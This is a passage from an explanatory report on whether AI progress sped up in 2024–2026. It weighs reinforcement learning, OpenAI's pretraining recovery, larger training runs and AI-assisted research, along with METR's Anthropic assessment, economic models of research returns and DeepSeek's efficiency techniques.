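The starting dates are an equally serious limit. OpenAI's loss series begins with GPT-3.5, so it has no trend from before ChatGPT to compare with the later one. Epoch AI added one GPT-3.5 result from March 2022 to the ECI, but almost everything else in the index is from 2023 or later. Even if the pace was constant from 2023 to mid-2024, neither series can show whether it was faster or slower than in 2020. Capability density is the only row with data from before 2022, and its earlier slope relies on a single benchmark and probably few models.

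Loss data for open models released before ChatGPT would not be hard to produce. Ivanov's procedure requires only publicly downloadable models and text written after they were trained. GPT-2 and several other models from before 2022 can be downloaded, though Ivanov's own data start in January 2025.

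## What explains the speed-ups of 2024 and 2026?

Reinforcement learning is the best explanation for the 2024 speed-up, because OpenAI's scores rose while its pretraining loss hardly changed. The changes of late 2025 and 2026 are harder to explain. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current speed-up, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. OpenAI's recovery from two years of trouble with pretraining could explain much of the fall in its loss.

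### Did reinforcement learning arrive at different times?

If reinforcement learning caused a speed-up, scores should rise with little change in pretraining loss, and they should rise most on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Both happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when its flagship reasoning models all shared one pretrained model, according to SemiAnalysis.

nostalgebraist extends this explanation to Anthropic, whose slope also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, AI programs that write and test software and can therefore help to develop the next model. Nobody proposed this for 2024, when agents were much weaker. nostalgebraist asks why two such similar changes should have different causes, and suggests that Anthropic simply reached large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Anthropic had been improving slightly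 faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so the same doubling would let it catch up and take the lead.

METR's findings partly support this. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, although Anthropic redacted the details. dprkay notes that METR quotes one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, but readers can see only that it is a "non-AI factor". That factor could be reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell.

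The timing at Anthropic is a problem for nostalgebraist's argument. OpenAI's faster trend began with the first reasoning models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before its own faster trend began. The argument therefore works only if large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic began long after its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning also would not explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss probably began to fall faster in 2026.

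The explanation also implies that progress will slow. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute and can no longer grow so cheaply. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again. The growth in Anthropic's scores had not slowed by October 2026, so either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or another source of progress had replaced it.

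### Did OpenAI catch up with its own research?

gw explains the bend in OpenAI's loss curve with events that were already public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend that METR found in February.

In gw's account, OpenAI fixed the problems that had held back larger pretraining runs, applied two years of ordinary improvements made by people, and then used its accumulated chips for a few runs, each larger than the last. The dates fit this account, since gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but treats it as the explanation that any alternative must improve on, and criticizes Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for leaving it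 out.

Other sources support the premise that pretraining had stalled. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes very little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scaled it up by another factor of ten, but OpenAI quietly retired the model. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had since fixed its pretraining problems and expected even faster progress as a result.

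By a rough calculation, this could reduce the speed-up from sevenfold to roughly twofold. On METR's second line, the loss falls by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026. Spread over those nine months and the two stalled years, that fall is about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the slope of METR's first line. Even twofold is probably too high, because the stalled years made the first line flatter.

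If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers may not have worked any faster in 2026. On a chart of loss by release date, a method's effect first appears when a large model uses it, which can be long after its discovery. The steep fall in loss should also end once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements and spare chips.

This explanation applies only to OpenAI. It fits Anthropic's less distinct bend, since Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily. But it can't explain why Anthropic has a bend at all, or why the company's scores began to rise faster.

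### Did training runs simply grow?

Training compute has grown for years, so steady growth cannot explain a change of pace. For compute to explain it, either the growth must have sped up or one model must have received an unusually large increase. A single large increase should appear as a jump in scores, after which progress returns to its earlier rate.

Anthropic's Mythos looked like such a jump. In May 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos had made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Outside estimates, however, put it on trend on Epoch AI's version. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or catching up, and an unusually large training run. He couldn't rule out that models were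 acquiring general skills for long tasks, or that AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Later data make it less likely that a jump alone explains the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. dprkay agrees that the slope changed too, but still finds it hard not to assume a jump as well. Without the Mythos models, the trend is even steeper, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models can't keep gaining on Mythos at that rate for long. dprkay attributes part of the steeper trend to Anthropic now being able to distil from Mythos, which would make some of the recent progress catch-up.

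METR had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. dprkay points out that METR's finding could rule out a steeper trend in compute without ruling out a one-time jump at Mythos. dprkay reasons that if Mythos was on trend, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 probably used less compute than the trend would predict. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

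### What did METR find at Anthropic?

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

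METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
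| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at its earlier pace. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. All these figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader ability. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top score on many of the benchmarks.

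METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

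The 80% figure is the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

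METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

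The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for policy because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

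### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The share of work that AI leads is different from the speed-up it causes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For the whole to finish twice as fast, AI would also have to help a lot with the work that people still lead.

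The February figure supports METR's view that other factors mattered at first. Anthropic's faster trend began in October 2025, four months before Claude led 1% of the work, and new methods usually take months to appear in a finished model. AI could still have helped people write code during that time.

Measured code output has risen sharply, but the increase is hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

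Epoch AI looked at the codebase of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This measures the effort behind the code, so it is a better sign of useful work than a count of lines. But it covers software development on one product, and is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI finds better training methods.

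*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) cites OpenAI's own data, in which researchers' use of tokens and coding tools had risen by about 900% since July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 considers this levelling-off evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI has models nearly as useful as Anthropic's and should have seen a similar speed-up. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure, since AI could help researchers choose better ones. It may also have levelled off because OpenAI had no more chips to run them on.

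Agents working alone have done little in the NanoGPT speedrun, the one public contest where progress is easy to measure. METR gave several models the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and let them try to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but people would have done better with any budget above roughly $3,000. METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes $2,500 in labour, so $3,000 would pay for a gain of only just over 1%. The test did not measure how much agents help the people who direct them, which is probably the more important contribution at Anthropic.

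### Could AI have doubled the pace?

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra uses two to three times as fast, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.
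2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and experiments do not speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain needed by now is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. However, the calculation assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so it only shows what would have to be true if it did. Self-reports are also weak evidence. In May, Todd cited a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's researchers then reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research put it at about 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2-fold.

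Hiring could explain some of the change. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it. One called it the most important factor, and the other called it one of the two most important. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but this would explain a speed-up only if the number is growing faster than before.

### What does this imply about bottlenecks?

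Experiments need chips, so a shortage of compute could limit progress even if AI provided unlimited research labour. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment counts against the most extreme version of this view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR attributes most of that doubling to AI.

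Davidson finds a more moderate view plausible, in which compute limits progress only at several times the present pace. A doubling does not test that view or show whether many methods depend on ever larger training runs. If they do, progress could slow if those runs stopped growing. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

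Even the argument against the extreme view is incomplete, because the public finding concerns training compute, while the supposed bottleneck is compute for experiments. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew unusually fast after October 2025, the speed-up would be compatible with a severe bottleneck. Davidson notes that his reasoning may not hold if experimental compute or hiring grew faster. Otherwise, he argues, anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that the same research effort now produces more progress than expected.

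### Where competition comes in, and which data would help

Competition is most directly relevant to larger training runs, because companies competing for users and investors have a reason to spend more on compute. It may also have helped reinforcement learning spread, since other companies could see from OpenAI's o1 that the method worked and had a reason to follow. OpenAI could have recovered in pretraining without a rival, although pressure from rivals may have made the recovery more urgent. AI could speed up research even at a company with no competitors, since each model can help build the next.

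Competition was already intense in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but the best ability scores hardly rose during that year. So competition alone can't explain why the pace changed in September 2024 or October 2025.

Companies could separate most of these explanations by publishing pretraining loss against training compute for the methods they used at different dates. For example, a company could take its training recipes from January 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 and train several models of different sizes with each, which would give the kind of data that Davidson has asked for. The explanations predict different results:

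| Explanation | Loss at equal training compute | Ability after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Falls at the old pace | Rises sharply when each company scales up reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's recovery | Falls steadily in small test runs in 2024 and 2025, while released models barely improve | Rises when the stored methods reach large models |
| Larger training runs | Falls at the old pace | Rises only as fast as the growth in compute allows |
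| AI research | Falls faster if AI improves pretraining methods | Rises faster wherever researchers have strong agents |

These data would not show how much of a faster fall in loss at equal compute came from AI, hiring or more experiments, so companies would also need to publish how those inputs had grown. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic kept those estimates private to avoid helping its competitors.

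## Did competition speed up the search for better methods?

Competition brought far more money, computing power and people into AI research after 2022, which probably sped up the search for better methods. Nobody has measured by how much, and the public figures are consistent with almost no effect.

### What the race added

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3.7-fold a year since ChatGPT's release, and its staff about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's computing capacity at 103,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. By then Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. According to R&D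 World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Eli Lilly.

The chip totals include the computing that serves users, and final training runs use only a small part of the rest. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The remainder went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. A company can therefore greatly expand its research without training a larger model.

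Research compute has grown more slowly than total compute. R&D accounted for almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, by Epoch AI's figures, and about half of its compute in 2025. OpenAI's total capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so its R&D compute grew roughly threefold. Spending on R&D compute grew only 1.8-fold, from $5 billion to $9 billion. Estimates of how much research effort has grown therefore depend heavily on whether compute is measured in chips or dollars.

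More companies also means more independent teams, which can correct one another. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the rule for dividing compute, and a team at DeepMind found the error in it. That happened before the race, but with more teams, such corrections should come sooner.

Rivalry also gives companies a stronger reason to look for savings. A company with better methods can train a better model on the same chips, or sell the same ability for less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that leads at the frontier are small, so a company that stops improving its models would probably soon lose its advantage. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic similarly tells investors in its stock-market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

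The years before 2022 are much harder to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on staff, wages and compute at DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Their staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. They had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Their data therefore cannot show whether companies began to put a larger share of their compute into experiments after ChatGPT.

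### How economists model the production of ideas

More research effort does not have to produce proportionally faster progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. This β is unrelated to the β in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law.

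The exponent λ accounts for overlapping effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7), because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for others' results. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and a survey of published estimates cited by Erdil and colleagues found the effect to be fairly strong.

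The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.44, after efficiency has grown tenfold, the same research effort produces progress at 36% of the earlier pace (10^−0.44). Research effort therefore has to keep growing to maintain a steady rate of progress.

The ratio r = λ/β sums up the returns to research. When efficiency and inputs both grow at steady rates, the two powers on the right side of the equation have to balance, so β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of inputs. This gives a simple way to estimate r:

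r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. If inputs double each year and efficiency triples, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, so each doubling of inputs leads to about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. If inputs later triple each year and efficiency still only triples, r falls to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, because the faster growth in inputs has not sped up progress.

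Such data can't show why r falls. In the example, r falls from 1.6 to 1 if λ drops from 0.7 to 0.44 because rival teams increasingly repeat each other's work, or if β rises from 0.44 to 0.7 because the easy ideas have run out. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what the teams were working on.

The lower r may also be temporary. Suppose λ stays at 0.7 and β at 0.44, and inputs switch from doubling to tripling each year. By the equation above, progress speeds up gradually:

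| Years since the switch | Pace of efficiency gains | r, from dividing the growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0-fold a year | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.9-fold a year | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.7-fold a year | 1.4 |
| 3 | 5.2-fold a year | 1.5 |
| Long run | 5.7-fold a year | 1.6 |

An analyst who divided the growth rates soon after the switch would conclude that the extra effort was wasted, although the returns to research had not changed. The adjustment is slower when λ is smaller, and Erdil and colleagues warn that the shortcut can mislead then.

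### What is r for language models?

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from OpenAI's growth after November 2022. They weighted compute at about two-thirds and staff at one-third, based on how OpenAI divides its research budget. The combined input then grows about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r is about 0.96.

This looks like the second case in the example, in which inputs and efficiency both triple. But the threefold efficiency figure describes models up to early 2023, so the calculation divides the rate of progress before the race by the growth in inputs after it. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume a constant rate of progress, which rules out any speed-up from competition.

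The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. With Ho's later guess of tenfold a year, which includes post-training, r would be about 2 for the same inputs. He also says that progress may have sped up in recent years. Larger training runs may inflate the tenfold figure, though Davidson expects their effect on r to be small.

The inputs are just as uncertain. OpenAI draws on academic research, and the transformer relies on residual connections, which came from image recognition. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers instead, their central estimates of r were above 1 for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning, all with wide margins of error. They think effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so counting both would give a higher r than counting OpenAI alone. The race also moved researchers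 between universities and companies, and one who leaves a university for OpenAI adds to the company's headcount but not to the number of people working on AI.

According to Erdil and colleagues, analysts often cannot find any measure of inputs that fits the record of progress significantly better than assuming λ is zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, but the difficulty of ruling it out shows how little we can learn from these records about the effect of additional effort. The effect of competition is even harder to measure.

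### The case that the race added little

The two largest known gains in pretraining, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, came before ChatGPT. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these two account for 91% of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. If so, much of the progress measured after 2022 came from using older ideas in larger training runs. Ho argues that, in that case, the usual models overstate the effect of research effort, because none of them includes larger training runs as a source of efficiency gains.

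However, the calculation covers only pretraining, so it excludes the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, a major advance from the years of competition.

Some ideas may also become worth using only once models are large enough, in which case hiring more researchers would not have made them useful much sooner. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, however many people had worked on it.

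But the race also led companies to spend more on computing, so this argument doesn't show that competition was unimportant. How much the extra computing helped depends on how large experiments need to be. A company with three times the research compute can run three times as many experiments if small ones are enough. But if experiments have to be nearly as large as the final training run, and final runs also triple in size, it can run only as many as before.

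Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities by examining how research compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should buy much more compute per employee when its relative price falls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the strength of this response. When σ is above 1, companies can largely replace one input with the other. When σ is zero, they need the two in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

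With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28% more compute per employee. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, a company short of compute could make up for it by hiring people to design better experiments. If the second is right, new staff would achieve little unless the company could also run more large experiments.

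The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant too. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The ratio they assumed is also doubtful. By Denain and Wu's later estimate, OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final training runs, not a third as much. An error that stayed the same in every year would not affect σ, but nobody knows how the ratio has changed.

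If a shortage of large experiments limits the search for better methods, competition may have started to speed it up only recently. For years, companies used much of their additional compute to train larger models, so each experiment near the frontier took more compute too. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that training runs were growing more slowly while companies kept adding chips. Companies therefore had more compute relative to the size of a training run and could run more experiments near the frontier.

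Even with enough chips, a company can't speed up research indefinitely by adding people, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The standard model has no such limit, so it would predict instant, infinite progress from infinite inputs. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, would not make infinite progress in five minutes. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that limits on how well people can divide work, coordinate it and combine the results could cap progress. A sudden rush of new companies would run into the same problem, and rival companies cannot coordinate their research as one company could.

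### What would have happened without the race?

Estimating the effect of competition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if competition had been weaker, which could have come about in several ways. If ChatGPT had attracted little interest, companies might have kept their research teams small and continued to publish their methods. If OpenAI had kept the market to itself, it might still have spent heavily, because lowering the cost of serving a billion users would be profitable even without a rival. Or another company might have released a popular chatbot a year later, since the technology already existed, and started the same race then.

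The estimated effect of the race depends on which of these worlds we compare it with. The race probably added a great deal of research effort compared with the first world, but compared with the third, it mainly made that effort happen a year earlier.

No study can observe what would have happened without the race. It reached all the leading developers at about the same time, so there is no comparable group that was unaffected. Universities and smaller companies are poor stand-ins for one because they learned from the leaders and lost staff to them. Comparing the years before and after 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because training runs also grew, reasoning models appeared, and researchers changed how they measure progress.

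Progress can also jump for reasons outside a field. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency improved gradually from 2013 and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. An analyst who compared Stockfish's progress only with its own developers' effort would have credited them with research done by others.

Even a substantial effect of competition might be too small to detect. Suppose inputs would have doubled each year without the race and tripled with it, with the same λ and β as in the table. After three years, efficiency would have grown about 27-fold without the race and 74-fold with it. The race would have put the field 2.8-fold ahead, or about 11 months of progress at the old pace. Ho's 80% range for a single year's gain, from 2-fold to 50-fold, is far wider than this 2.8-fold difference.

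### Experiments instead of more curve fitting

Ho and Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that further statistical work on existing data would add little, and called for experiments. They were writing about whether AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software. The answer to that question, like the effect of competition, depends on how much progress extra research effort produces.

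One of their proposals is to give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves a model's efficiency. Random assignment would isolate the effect of compute, which company data can't do because the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best staff and the most money. If groups with four times the compute found hardly any more improvements, a shortage of chips could not be the main constraint on research at that scale. Varying team size in the same way would give a direct estimate of λ within a team.

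A second proposed set of experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments can guide large runs, and competition could speed up discovery by adding people and small clusters. A third set would hold the algorithms fixed and vary the training data, to find out how much of the measured progress comes from better data. Companies can buy better data, so if data matters most, the money that competition brought in may have produced efficiency gains without many new ideas.

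Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the main practical obstacle, which is that testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Only a few companies can afford that, and they compete with one another. Experiments also could not recreate the secrecy, staff poaching and pressure to release products that together make up the race. They could show how much progress more compute or more people produce under controlled conditions, which is the part of the question least settled by public data.

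## What does DeepSeek show about competition and efficiency?

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was more capable than GPT-4 but took about a sixth of the training compute that outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. This works out to an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, so V3 roughly fits the existing trend, even though DeepSeek used several new methods. Rivalry, a shortage of chips and learning from American models may all have contributed, but nobody has measured how much each mattered.

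### How V3 saves computing

When a transformer writes text, it uses attention to relate each new token to the earlier ones. In every layer, it stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes multi-head latent attention, which compresses a token's keys and values into one short list and expands them again when needed. In a hypothetical layer with 100 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 100 numbers, the cache would normally hold 20,000 numbers per token. Compressing them into a list of 600 would shrink the cache to 3% of that size.

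Compressed attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. To make training cheaper, DeepSeek relied on a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. Its layers contain many small networks called experts. A router selects 8 out of 256 for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), while shared experts process every token. Having many small experts allows far more combinations to be used for each token than having a few large ones.

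A router may send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty made the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

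DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. The 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can reduce the precision of all the numbers that share its scaling factor. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor and added up partial results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

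Using numbers with fewer bits saves time and memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a FLOP count doesn't reflect the benefit. It also doesn't reflect the benefit of DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for letting chips exchange data while they compute. Without such a schedule, V3's chips would have needed about as much time for communication as for computation.

### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3, without first showing it worked examples. Simple rules checked the final answers and the format. The success rate on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, with 16 attempts per question on 32 questions at every step. DeepSeek scored each attempt against the average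 for its question, which saves much memory and computation because the usual alternative trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the scores. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce R1.

Attention takes a lot of compute in long reasoning, because each token in a standard transformer attends to all the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces sparse attention to reduce this compute. A lightweight component called the indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, this is about a sixtieth of what full attention would cover. The total saving is smaller, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. DeepSeek added the method to an existing model by training it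 on about 950 billion more tokens, and found no substantial loss of performance.

DeepSeek also devoted a larger share of its compute to post-training for V3.2 than for V3. Post-training took about 0.2% of V3's chip hours, but V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

In its 2026 V4 models, DeepSeek combined sparse attention with further compression of the cache. In some layers, V4 merges the entries of every four tokens into one and then selects the most relevant merged entries. In others, it compresses the cache much more heavily and attends to all of it. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a length of one million tokens the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the cache is about 2% of the size a standard design would need.

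| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. Including its extra training for sparse attention, V3.2 took at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or 1.4 times as much as V4-Flash. This 1.4-fold figure is a lower limit on the gain in training efficiency, because V4-Flash was also the better model. V4-Flash saves even more compute in use, since it has only about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek trained it on twice as much text as V3.2, so this is another case of a developer accepting longer training to get a smaller model.

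### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of it and post-training for only $10,000. DeepSeek notes that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the training of the R1-type model whose outputs helped to train V3.

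Comparing the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run with an American company's whole budget is misleading. Final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its R&D compute for V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which would have cost around $1 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number.

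### Did V3 follow the existing trend?

V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵ according to outside estimates. That is a 6.1-fold reduction in compute, or about 2.8-fold a year (6.1^(12/21)). OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, and if the true figure was 10²⁵, the reduction would be only 1.9-fold a year.

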